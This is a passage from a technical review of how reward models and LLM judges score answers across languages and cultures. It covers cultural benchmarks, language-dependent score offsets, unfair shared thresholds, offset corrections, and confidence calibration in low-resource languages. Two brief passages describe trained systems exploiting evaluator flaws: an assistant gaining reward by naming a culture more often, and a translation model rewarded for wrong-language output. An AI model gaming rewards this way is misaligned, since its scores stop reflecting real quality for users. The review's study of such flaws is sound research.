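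The search covered only titles and abstracts in one archive, so the exact proportions may not hold for the field. The review also found that ten of the 33 papers used GPT models as their only judges. A second judge could have revealed some disagreements, but it wouldn't have replaced a human check, because the judges in PRIMEAPE shared many mistakes.

### When the better answer depends on the culture

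Researchers usually count it against a judge if its verdict changes between languages. That is fair when the better answer is the same everywhere, as with a geometry problem, but not for a question about second helpings, because a reply that is polite at one family's table may be rude at another's. A judge that always repeats its English verdict will get some of these cases wrong, yet researchers would count its high kappa between languages as a success.

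*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test built around such cases. It covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language use such as idioms. The evaluator has to find the one good answer among four. Strong models wrote the good answers using accurate reference material about the culture, while the bad answers came from models given references that didn't match it. Annotators checked 200 sets per culture and agreed with the intended labels more than 80% of the time.

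LLM judges took seven of the top ten places, led by Qwen3-235B with an average of 76.5%. The best classifier averaged 73.0%. In English, however, all three classifiers in the top ten (74.9 to 77.5%) beat all seven judges (at most 71.5%). A judge came first in each of the other nine languages. This pattern would be expected if classifiers learn mainly from English preferences. The paper instead attributes the English result to judges struggling to choose between good answers about English idioms. Because the questions differ between cultures, comparing evaluators within a language is more informative than comparing one evaluator's scores across languages.

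Values were the hardest domain, and scores varied widely between cultures. The questions come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries for their opinions. An evaluator has to know what people in a place commonly believe, but those people also disagree with each other, and a single correct answer hides that disagreement.

CARB scores were also better than M-RewardBench scores at predicting how assistants would do on questions about local culture. The researchers tuned an assistant with each of 17 reward models and tested the assistants on three sets of these questions. CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in the results, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. This is good evidence that a translated general test misses cultural knowledge. The comparison may overstate CARB's advantage, though, because GPT-4o turned source material into many of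 CARB's questions and also graded the assistants on two of the three question sets.

An evaluator can choose the correct answer without understanding the culture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish customs and measured how the scores changed. One edit changed the central cultural fact, which should affect the score a lot. The others kept the fact but rephrased the answer, removed the name of the culture or changed the language. The strongest evaluators' scores changed most when the fact changed. For seven of the ten evaluators, the superficial edits had a larger effect, and an assistant trained on those scores could gain reward by mentioning a culture's name more often.

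Training a 7-billion-parameter judge to write down cultural criteria before its verdict raised its score from 62.6% to 78.8% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB. Another judge of the same size, trained on the same data with an existing method, reached 75.5%, so most of the gain probably came from the data. None of CARB's ten languages is as poorly supported as Yoruba. The method also needs cultural examples that someone has to collect.

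Readers might also differ in their taste in writing. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts, such as poems and advertisements. The team removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators, all native speakers for the Chinese texts, scored the remaining texts for originality, style and emotional effect.

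Most evaluators were close to guessing in both languages. Fourteen LLM judges averaged about 55% in English and 52% in Chinese, and OpenAI's o3 chose the text that people liked less in 58% of the Chinese pairs. Four classifiers averaged 52.7% across the two languages, though two of them have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which is probably a copying error. The abstract reports 81.8% for reward models that reason before scoring, which is the English result of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two reasoning reward models scored between 50% and 63%.

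Some evaluators did better in English and others in Chinese, which Ying and colleagues attribute to each model's training data rather than a general difference between the languages. In their results, evaluators judged style poorly even when no text had been translated. Because Chinese and English readers never judged answers to the same request, the results don't show whether their tastes differ.

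## Why the same answer gets different scores in different languages

The tests so far mostly measured which of two answers an evaluator prefers. A fair cut-off also requires equally good answers to score the same in every language, and the usual way of training reward models does nothing to ensure this.

### Why training leaves the offset free

Suppose a reward model adds a constant b to every score in one language, on top of a reward r that reflects quality. For two answers A and B in that language, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

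P(A preferred to B) = σ([r(A) + b] − [r(B) + b]) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The constant cancels, so neither the training loss nor pairwise accuracy depends on b, and adding more pairs within the language doesn't help.

*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, states that scores are comparable only between items that training comparisons connect. If every training pair stays within one language, no comparison connects English answers to Hindi ones. The offset between their scores isn't random, because a neural network uses the same weights for both languages. But it comes from the base model and side effects of training, not from annotators judging that Hindi answers deserve higher scores. Training that compares answers across languages, as Lee and colleagues' ranking method does, would link the two languages' score levels.

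Here is an invented example with an offset of 3:

| | Better answer | Worse answer | Margin | Probability that the better one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Hindi | 5 | 4 | 1 | 73% |

The reward model ranks the English and Hindi pairs correctly and with the same confidence. But if a developer releases only answers that score above 3, English users get neither answer and Hindi users get both. Thresholds of 1.5 for English and 4.5 for Hindi would release only the better answer in each language.

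The derivation doesn't cover LLM judges that grade one answer at a time, because they may not have been trained with this loss. A developer has to measure whether a 4 in Hindi means the same as a 4 in English.

### The same content in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured how scores for the same answer differ between languages in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (July 2026). They gave eight evaluators the English RewardBench items and their M-RewardBench translations, with 100 items per language in each of four categories. Four were reward models, and the other four were LLM judges, which graded answers from 1 to 5 following instructions in the language of the answer. They scored only the rejected answer from each pair, because scores for the good answers bunched near the top. Their results therefore describe how evaluators treat bad answers.

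The judges gave these answers an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. Zhou and colleagues found that the reward models' scores averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean in Greek and 0.54 below it in English, the lowest of all 23 languages. Languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl pages tended to receive higher rewards, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The judges' scores showed a weaker association in the same direction.

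None of the "lower-resource" languages in the test has as few resources as Yoruba or Swahili, so the trend may not hold for languages like those. The trend also has exceptions. Indonesian, which the paper classes as medium-resource, had nearly the lowest rewards, level with Chinese. The scores from M-Prometheus, the only judge trained specifically for multilingual evaluation, varied most between languages, and it ranked English fourth from the top and Arabic near the bottom.

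The evaluators mostly gave their highest and lowest average scores to the same languages, but the sizes of the offsets differed. The correlation between the language averages of two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.59, and for some pairs from different model families it was close to zero. A developer therefore can't use offsets measured on someone else's reward model.

### What one threshold does

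Zhou and colleagues then set one threshold for each evaluator and category, at the median score, and measured the share of answers in each language that scored above it, the acceptance rate. All the answers were rejected ones, so a higher acceptance rate means that more bad answers get through. Averaged over the four reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 43.0 percentage points in hard chat and 36.9 in safety.

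One Skywork reward model accepted 23% of the English safety answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. In one item, a user asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges the premise and the worse one treats it as true. The model ranked the two correctly in both languages, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so it accepted only the Ukrainian version.

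Some, but not most, combinations of evaluator, language and category had the pairwise accuracy above 90% that the paper's headline cites alongside these gaps. The reward models averaged 83 to 91%, and the judges 80 to 88% with ties counted as correct. Even where accuracy exceeded 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points, so the main point holds. But a drop in pairwise accuracy was sometimes a warning sign. The reward model URM's accuracy fell from 97% on English chat to 56% on Hebrew chat, and Hebrew was also one of the languages with the most inflated scores.

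Two further judges showed the same pattern, including Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it grades:

| Judge and category | Highest minus lowest average grade | Rank correlation with page share | Acceptance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, hard chat | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, hard chat | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 |

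The paper calls these frontier judges, but much stronger models now exist and may behave differently. Some of the difference in the judges' scores may also come from the translated instructions. Mehrabi and colleagues found that switching the instructions from English to the language of the answer lowered Qwen2.5 72B's grades by 0.74 in French and 0.58 in Spanish, but barely changed them in most African languages. Zhou and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 72B as a judge. Their reward models received no instructions, so translation of the instructions can't explain the offsets in those models' scores.

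### Is uncertainty the cause?

It is odd that evaluators are more generous in languages they handle less well. Zhou and colleagues suspected that a model with only a vague idea of good Hebrew holds Hebrew answers to a lower standard. To test this, they measured how surprising each answer was to the language model underneath the reward model:

surprise = −Σ_j log P(token j | the prompt and the earlier tokens).

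The researchers summed surprisal, a measure of how improbable each token is under the model, instead of averaging it per token. Models split text in less familiar languages into more tokens, so dividing by the number of tokens would cancel much of the extra surprisal the researchers wanted to measure.

When results from all four reward models were pooled, languages with more surprising text had higher average rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was much less consistent across the 16 separate combinations of model and category, averaging 0.38 and ranging from −0.66 to 0.86.

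The surprise figures also look wrong. For URM, which is based on Llama 3.1, they average 33.5 per token in English and 34.0 in Hebrew. Guessing uniformly at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would give only ln(128,000) ≈ 11.8, and a working language model should average far less than that on ordinary English. Since the figure per token hardly varies, the sum is in effect a count of tokens, roughly 110 for an average English answer and 280 for a Hebrew one. For this model at least, the correlation may show only that answers with more tokens get higher rewards.

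Zhou and colleagues also tried measures that don't use token probabilities, which provide better evidence. They had two LLM judges assess each answer five times and measured how much the assessments differed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement had higher average grades, with rank correlations of 0.68 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.65 for Llama 3.1 70B. Across individual answers, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.24. URM predicts five qualities of an answer, and the spread among those predictions correlated with reward at 0.73 across languages and 0.92 across answers. However, URM computes its reward from the same five predictions, so some of that correlation may come from how the reward is calculated.

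An answer's language helps predict its reward even when its surprise is known, which suggests that uncertainty isn't the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues used three regressions to predict the reward from surprise alone, from language alone and from both. Adding language to surprise improved the prediction significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations. It raised the share of variation in rewards explained from 1.4% to 20.5% for one Skywork model on hard chat, but only from 21.9% to 24.6% for the reward model BTRM on reasoning.

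Uncertainty should also raise scores within a single language, so that more surprising Hindi answers score higher than less surprising ones. This happened only in some cases. With URM, more surprising answers scored higher in all 23 languages on safety, but lower in all 23 on hard chat. With Skywork-Gemma on reasoning, more surprising answers scored higher within every language, but languages with more surprising text had lower average scores.

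Uncertainty often accompanies high scores, but it doesn't explain the offset. The same is true of token counts, because they closely track the surprise figures for URM. Translation could help explain why English scored lowest, since only the English text was original and a translator can smooth over the faults that made an answer bad. But it doesn't explain why Greek scored so much higher than Indonesian.

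### Higher scores or middling scores?

Like Zhou and colleagues, Son and colleagues found that bad answers score too high, and both studies used the Llama-based Skywork reward model. Son and colleagues found middling scores in languages with less data, but only the good answers lost points there. Zhou and colleagues scored only bad answers, so the two results do not conflict.

The studies suggest different things about how good answers are scored, and this affects what a developer should do. If there is a true offset that raises every Hindi score by the same amount, good Hindi answers are overrated as much as bad ones. If scores are squeezed toward the middle, good Hindi answers are underrated. Suppose a good and a bad answer score 5 and 1 in English and 4 and 2 in Hindi. A threshold of 3.5 works in both languages. But a developer who looks only at the bad answers will see an apparent offset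 of 1 and subtract it from every Hindi score. The good Hindi answer then scores 3 and fails.

The evidence on good answers points more toward compressed scores than toward a general upward shift. In Mehrabi and colleagues' study, where most of the answers were human-written, the English average was between 0.13 points below and 0.21 points above the low-resource average, depending on the prompting strategy. In mathematics, it was between 0.79 points below and 0.54 points above. The judges therefore didn't consistently give higher scores in low-resource languages. This is weak evidence, because many of the grades were already near the maximum and the languages didn't all have the same test items.

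Zhou and colleagues' data also contain hints that reward models score answers within a narrower range in some languages. The rewards for bad answers were most spread out in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, and least in Persian, at 4.69. The models also ranked pairs less accurately in several of the languages with the highest scores, as they would if the scores for good and bad answers were closer together. Scoring the good answers in the same pairs would show whether this is happening in these models.

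The idea that judges are too generous outside English goes back to *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared GPT-4's grades with more than 20,000 human judgments and found that GPT-4 tended to give high grades. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority 97% of the time in English but only 78% in Japanese, where three annotators agreed with each other 91% of the time. The study included no low-resource language. Its texts came from an application that ran on GPT-4, so some of the generosity may have been a preference for its own output.

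The direction of the bias can also change when a judge compares answers in two languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that some judges almost always chose an English answer over one in another language, even when the question was in that language. A judge that gives English lower scores when it rates answers separately could still favour English in a direct comparison, so developers need to test the format they plan to use.

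### Where an offset does harm

An offset is harmless when every comparison stays within one language. It does harm once scores from different languages meet:

| Use of the scores | Does a language offset matter? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several Hindi answers to one prompt | No |
| Building preference pairs from Hindi answers to one prompt | No |
| Applying one threshold to all languages | Yes |
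| Keeping the highest-scoring examples from a multilingual dataset | Yes |
| Comparing an assistant's average score in Hindi and in English | Yes |
| Training an assistant that can choose which language to answer in | Yes |

The most familiar case is using one score threshold for every language. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. The study found that, with the same threshold for both languages, the service would have moderated roughly four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. Perspective API isn't a reward model, but using one threshold for a reward model's scores across languages creates the same problem.

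Scoring errors are harder to notice when developers use a reward model to filter a dataset. If they keep the top 10% of answers from a mixed-language collection, and bad Hindi answers score higher than equally bad English ones, the Hindi portion will be larger and worse than it should be. An assistant trained on the filtered data would learn from worse answers in Hindi than in English, even though the scores looked equally good in both languages.

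In reinforcement learning, much depends on which answers the method compares. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and replaces each reward with

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the group's average score removes the offset caused by language only if all the answers in the group are in the same language. Otherwise, the assistant learns to use whichever language the reward model overrates.

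*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in translation. Liu and colleagues trained translation models with rewards from automatic quality scorers, which mostly check whether the output contains the source's meaning. In one English-to-Chinese example, a scorer gave 97.9 to a Korean translation and 90.0 to a Chinese output that repeated itself. Training on such scores can reward a model for answering in the wrong language, so they gave every wrong-language output the lowest quality score, −25.

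Some developers want answers in several languages to compete. Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, let a model answer one training question in different languages, because what it knows about Greek etiquette, say, may come out better in one language than in another. The reward was the similarity in meaning between an answer and a reference answer. Raw similarity wasn't comparable, since two texts with the same meaning score differently depending on their languages. Guo and colleagues corrected it with

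corrected reward = s − λ(μ_pair − μ_all).

Here, s is the raw similarity, μ_pair is the average similarity of equivalent texts in that pair of languages, μ_all is the average over all pairs, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose equivalent English and Arabic texts average 0.70 and the overall average is 0.80. With λ = 1, an Arabic answer with a raw score of 0.65 against an English reference rises to 0.75. Guo and colleagues also tried replacing each score with its rank among known scores for the same language pair, which also corrects for differences in spread.

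With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method averaged 32.2 over five tests, compared with 30.4 for ordinary GRPO. With Llama 3.2 1B, the averages were 22.3 and 22.2. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't show how much the correction contributed.

### Correcting the scores

The same idea works for thresholds. Zhou and colleagues estimated each language's offset as

offset = average score in the language − average score over all languages,

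and subtracted it from every score in that language. Keeping the raw scores and raising the threshold by the offset has the same effect. The table shows the acceptance gap, averaged over the four reward models.

| Category | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Hard chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

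The correction reduced the gap by 60.9% on average. Zhou and colleagues also report that the correction removed 100% of the differences between the languages' average scores, but subtracting each language's average always does that. They appear to have estimated the offsets on the same answers they used to measure the gap, so the reduction on new answers could be smaller.

The paper attributes the remaining gap partly to evaluators scoring certain answers differently in certain languages. These differences made up 18.8% of the variation in scores after the correction, and a correction that uses one number per language cannot remove them. But chance probably accounts for much of the gap too. With 100 answers per language, the highest and lowest of 23 acceptance rates would differ by roughly 10 points even if the true rates were all equal.

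Differences in the spread of scores matter little when the threshold is at the median, but more when it is strict. If the English and Persian scores kept their standard deviations but were bell-shaped with an average of 0, about 9% of the English answers and 4% of the Persian ones would pass a threshold of 8. Correcting this requires rescaling the scores in each language as well as shifting them. Rescaling is related to fitting a separate temperature for each language.

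The data used to estimate the offset matters just as much. If a developer uses an assistant's everyday answers and the assistant writes worse Hindi than English, equalizing the average scores will hide the difference in quality and let poor Hindi answers through. Parallel items avoid this if the translations are equally good, and they should include both good and bad answers. Any correction by language also depends on identifying the language correctly, which can fail when a text mixes languages.

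Having several evaluators doesn't replace parallel items or human labels. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* describes a correction that needs no labels. It takes each judge's average score in each language and computes

adjustment = score − judge's average − language's average + overall average,

then subtracts the adjustment from the judge's scores in that language. Suppose one judge averages 60 in English and 70 in Hindi, and another averages 60 and 80. After the correction, the first has 57.5 and 72.5 and the second has 62.5 and 77.5. The judges now agree on how far apart the languages are, but both still score Hindi 15 points higher.

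The method can therefore make judges more consistent with each other. On seven languages of M-RewardBench, it raised five judges' agreement with the human labels from 68.7% to 76.6%. But it can't detect an error that all the judges share, as the paper points out. The pattern Zhou and colleagues found is partly a shared error, because most of their evaluators gave generous scores to the same few languages.

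## How far an evaluator's confidence can be trusted in low-resource languages

Adjusting an evaluator's scores for each language makes thresholds fairer, but it doesn't show which judgments are likely to be wrong. Developers use the evaluator's confidence for that, accepting confident judgments and sending the rest to a person or a stronger model. In a low-resource language such as Swahili, this works only if the evaluator's confidence drops when its accuracy does.

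### Where confidence comes from

A classifier reward model's confidence in a choice is the Bradley-Terry probability, σ(|margin|). A single answer's reward doesn't provide such a probability, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer before using rewards to block or route answers. Some reward models have a second output for uncertainty, which those in *RewardUQ* (2026) use to give lower and upper bounds on the preference probability. These bounds need checking too, since a lower bound of 70% is wrong if people prefer that answer only 60% of the time.

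The probability an LLM judge gives to the option it picks, such as "A", can serve as its confidence. Decision models return these probabilities directly. With an ordinary judge, a developer can take the valid options' probabilities for the first output token and rescale them to add up to 1. If "A" has a probability of 0.60, "B" has 0.20 and other words share the rest, the confidence in A is 0.60 / 0.80 = 75%. *CAMEL* (2026) instead uses a margin between log-probabilities, and found that accuracy rose with it in six language models.

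Many commercial models don't provide probabilities, so a developer can ask the judge the same question ten times and treat eight votes for response A as 80% confidence. But repetition only measures consistency, so a judge that misreads a Yoruba sentence the same way every time will look certain.

The judge can also state its confidence as a number. In pairwise tests, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.9% for the option probabilities of Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI. The ECE of stated confidence was 5.6% for Claude Haiku, 7.5% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 8.7% for Claude Opus. These results compare different models as well as different kinds of confidence, so they don't show that option probabilities are always better.

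### Stretching margins without changing a ranking

Suppose a reward model's margins in one language are all k times as large as in English, where k > 0. As with temperature scaling, the rankings and the AUROC within that language stay the same, but the confidence for a pair with an English margin of m changes from σ(m) to σ(km).

In this invented example, half of the pairs have a margin of 1 in English and half have a margin of 3. The model ranks 73% of the first half and 95% of the second half correctly, which matches its confidence. The table shows languages where its accuracy is the same but its margins are smaller or larger.

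| k | Confidence, first half | Confidence, second half | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 12 |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 10 |

A developer who accepts only judgments with at least 85% confidence would accept none of the pairs in the first row, half in the second and all in the third.

Filters based on the score margin itself have the same problem. *WildReward* reports that on an English test, a filter that kept only pairs with a margin above 0.2 retained about half of them, and the model ranked 87% of these correctly. The same cut-off would keep fewer pairs in a language where margins are smaller.

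The middling scores described in the previous section would shrink the margins between responses in languages with less data. This alone would make a reward model underconfident, but if its accuracy falls faster than its margins shrink, it will still be overconfident. The spread of scores also doesn't always change much between languages. Zhang and colleagues found that their English-trained reward model gave scores with similar averages and standard deviations across languages, though the main languages they studied were all well-resourced and European.

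### A direct measurement in French, German and Spanish

Few researchers have measured a reward model's calibration in more than one language. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, did so with a public OpenAssistant reward model. They took English posts, each with two summaries that people had compared, and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both.

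| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| French | French | 64.5% | 19.9% |
| German | German | 63.5% | 20.4% |
| Spanish | Spanish | 65.3% | 19.1% |
| English | French | 65.5% | 20.4% |
| French | English | 70.3% | 10.6% |

LeVine and colleagues attribute the extra calibration error to overconfidence. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE), or about 87% in English and 84% in the other three languages. By this estimate, confidence fell by less than 3 points while accuracy fell by 7 to 9. The language of the summaries mattered most. When only the post was in French, accuracy fell by 2 points and the ECE improved.

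The English text was also tested with words randomly inserted, deleted and replaced. Moderate damage to the summaries lowered accuracy faster than confidence. Heavy damage lowered confidence as well, and calibration became better than on the intact text. The translations had about the same effect as giving each word a 15% chance of damage.

A reward model's confidence in a low-resource language could be suitably low or too high. If the model has learned almost nothing of the language, its score margins may be close to zero, so its low confidence will match its low accuracy. But in the example from Ghosal and colleagues about hotwiring a car, the unsafe Bodo answer scored 1.19 points higher than the safe one, which implies 77% confidence in the wrong answer. A single example can't show how often this happens, and there seems to be no published expected calibration error for a reward model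 in Bodo, Yoruba or any similar language. The study by LeVine and colleagues also covers only one reward model, and translation errors may have caused some of that model's loss of accuracy.

Accuracy might serve as a rough guide where nobody has measured calibration. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the ECE of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers. They turned the four rewards into probabilities with

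P(A is best) = e^(r(A)) / (sum of e^(r) over all four answers).

Thies and colleagues compared different models on an English test and found that more accurate models tended to have a lower expected calibration error (ECE), though not always. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and exact instructions. If the same pattern holds across languages, a reward model that is less accurate in Swahili than in English is probably also less well calibrated in Swahili. But the study did not compare the same model in different languages.

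### Decision models in 14 languages

The most extensive evidence on confidence comes from decision models. They output confidence as an option probability, as an LLM judge can, and developers set thresholds on it in the same way. But they aren't reward models, and most of the test questions have a correct answer instead of a preferred one.

Du and colleagues tested 25 decision models in English and 13 other languages. On parallel items, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Overconfidence was greater than in English for 301 of the 325 combinations of model and non-English language.

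For each model, they then found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct, and applied that threshold to the other languages. The last column of the table shows how many answers a model could still accept if a developer raised the threshold until 95% of the accepted answers in a given language were also correct.

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy at the English threshold | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
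|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 61.5% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 66.7% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% | 70.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% | 72.2% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% | 79.9% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% | 79.2% |

At the English threshold, the models accepted 85% of answers in English and 80% in Tamil. For 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

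| Language and threshold | Accepted | Accepted but wrong | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 850 | about 43 | 150 |
| Tamil, English threshold | 800 | 80 | 200 |
| Tamil, its own threshold | 600 | 30 | 400 |

With the threshold set for English, Tamil speakers get nearly twice as many unreviewed errors as English speakers, even though the models send more of the Tamil requests for review. Raising the threshold removes most of these errors but increases the number of requests to review from 200 to 400.

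Part of the problem is that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less reliably on translated items. AUROC was 88.9% on English items and 86.7% on their translations, and in Tamil it fell from 89.5% to 85.3%. If the models had only been too confident by a constant amount, a higher threshold could have restored 95% accuracy without such a large loss of coverage.

How much overconfidence grows outside English depends on the task. In reasoning, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so confidence was still a good guide to accuracy. Overconfidence grew most on safety in Swahili, by 11.6 points. Much of that increase probably comes from a toxicity test that was already hard in English, where the models got only about 57% of items right. Their accuracy on it was 37 points lower in Swahili. Still, a Swahili content filter that refers only low-confidence cases to a moderator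 would leave many of its mistakes unreviewed.

The averages probably understate the growth in overconfidence, because about a fifth of the non-English items were the easier translations by a language model.

### Correcting confidence in each language

Du and colleagues tried temperature scaling separately in each language. With 500 labelled items per language, they reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%. In Tamil, it fell from 5.0% to 2.7%. With 50 items, the average did not improve. A temperature fitted on English overcorrected, leaving the models 2.1 points underconfident in other languages.

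Temperature scaling didn't help every model. For the two built on Qwen3.5, the best-fitting single temperature raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.8% to 9.0%, presumably because fitting minimizes a different measure of error. Developers therefore need to check the ECE afterward on items not used for fitting.

Correcting a threshold takes less data. With 50 labelled items in a language, Du and colleagues set a threshold that gave 93.7% accuracy on the remaining items, against a target of 95%. Accuracy reached 94.7% with 200 items and rose only another 0.2 points with 500. These are averages over many random samples, so a developer with one set of 50 items could do noticeably worse.

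The ECE figures are a poor way to compare languages. Before scaling, the ECE over all held-out items was higher in English (5.2%) than elsewhere (4.1%). When Du and colleagues computed the ECE for each test and then averaged over task types, the order reversed, with 7.2% in English and 9.5 to 9.8% in Swahili, Tamil and Thai. Pooling lets overconfidence on one task cancel underconfidence on another, as in the earlier Yoruba and English example. The mix of tasks also differed between languages. The changes in accuracy and confidence on parallel items are better evidence because the questions are the same in each language.

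Similar corrections can help evaluators that give scores instead of choosing options. *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) studied automatic scorers that give an interval around each translation's score. Most methods' intervals were too narrow, and the share containing the true score varied by language pair. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples with known scores to widen the intervals until they contain the true score as often as the developer requires. Doing this separately for each language pair made that share more even across pairs, but it requires known scores for each one.

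### The role of the base model

Some base models are much weaker than others in particular languages. In Tamil, the eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. One developer's Qwen-based model lost 15.0 points, while the same developer's model based on Gemma 4 lost 3.0. The choice of base model made little difference in German, Spanish and Malay.

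Across all the models, language explained 60% of the variation in accuracy loss, and the base model, including its strengths in each language, explained 34%. For the growth in overconfidence, the shares were 42% and 20%. Another 22% came from differences between decision models with the same base, so how a developer tunes a model affects its confidence more than its accuracy loss.

Du and colleagues tested this with 81 fine-tuning runs. Before tuning, Gemma 4 was almost equally confident in every language, although its accuracy varied, and its expected calibration error outside English averaged 17.1%. Ordinary training on decision tasks reduced the error to about 10%, but the accuracy gap with English hardly changed. Label smoothing, a common way to discourage extreme probabilities, made overconfidence outside English slightly worse.

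Training data in the target language helped most when the base model was weak. With 24,000 English training items, Qwen3.8 lost 19.6 points in Tamil. Replacing 2,000 of them with Tamil items reduced the loss to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. The same changes made no clear difference to Gemma 4. Updating all of the model's weights instead of a small added set didn't help further.

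English data can also make a model less accurate in other languages. Adding English items about search relevance lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy on the Tamil version of that task from 93.7% to 67.0%. Its English accuracy changed by no more than 3 points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the drop.

Developers can also reward calibration directly. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained this way, with about 72% of its 262,834 training examples drawn from a set for Indian languages. After training, how often the judge gave each rank matched the labels much more closely, but this does not show that its confident verdicts in Hindi were more often right.

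### Mixed results for Jev

Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026), in *Does System One Transfer?*, found that Jev's calibration was not generally worse in low-resource languages. They gave Jev sentences in Indonesian regional languages, such as Buginese and Madurese, and asked it to identify their sentiment or emotion. They had preregistered a prediction that Jev's expected calibration error would be higher in these languages than in Indonesian. It was 3.6 points lower on one sentiment test and 2.0 points lower on another, with no clear difference for emotion.

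Jev became less accurate in these languages, but its confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy, unlike the confidence of the open models in Du and colleagues' study. The difference could come from the model or the task. Native speakers had translated the test sentences from Indonesian, and giving Jev the original instead of the Buginese translation raised its accuracy by 37 points. Being translated may also have made the sentences easier than everyday regional text.

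Fadli and colleagues conclude that Jev's confidence was nevertheless a worse guide to its errors in the regional languages. Their measure sorts the answers from most to least confident, computes the error rate among the top k, and averages this over every k. It was worse in those languages on all three tests. But this measure also gets worse when accuracy falls, even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones just as well. For example, if confidence were random, the measure would be close to the overall error rate. The drop in AUROC in Du and colleagues' data is therefore better evidence that confidence becomes less informative.

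*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set Jev's confidence threshold on US English requests so that at least 95% of accepted answers should be correct, then applied the same threshold to other languages. Accuracy on accepted answers fell below 95% in 86% of random draws in Afrikaans and in all of them in Amharic. These rates don't measure how far below 95% it fell. Jev was still right on 93.4% of all the Afrikaans items and 90.5% of all the Amharic ones.

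For the open model Laya, setting the threshold with labelled items in the language itself reduced the failure rate from 100% to 51% in Afrikaans and to zero in Amharic. The Amharic result may be misleading, because Laya was right on only 34% of the Amharic items and a model can easily meet an accuracy target by accepting almost nothing.

Jev's thresholds transferred well between two high-resource languages. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested it on 172 medical exam questions in Spanish and English. In each language, about three quarters of Jev's answers met a 90% confidence threshold, and 98.5% of those were correct. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.0% in Spanish and 1.0% in English, but this difference had no visible effect at the threshold. Another decision model was about 7 points overconfident in both languages, so the choice of model mattered more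 than the language.

### Jev as a judge

Unlike these Jev results, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tests how well Jev judges another model's answers, in up to 47 language varieties. Jev is attractive for this work because GPT-6.1 costs 31 to 61 times as much on the same tests.

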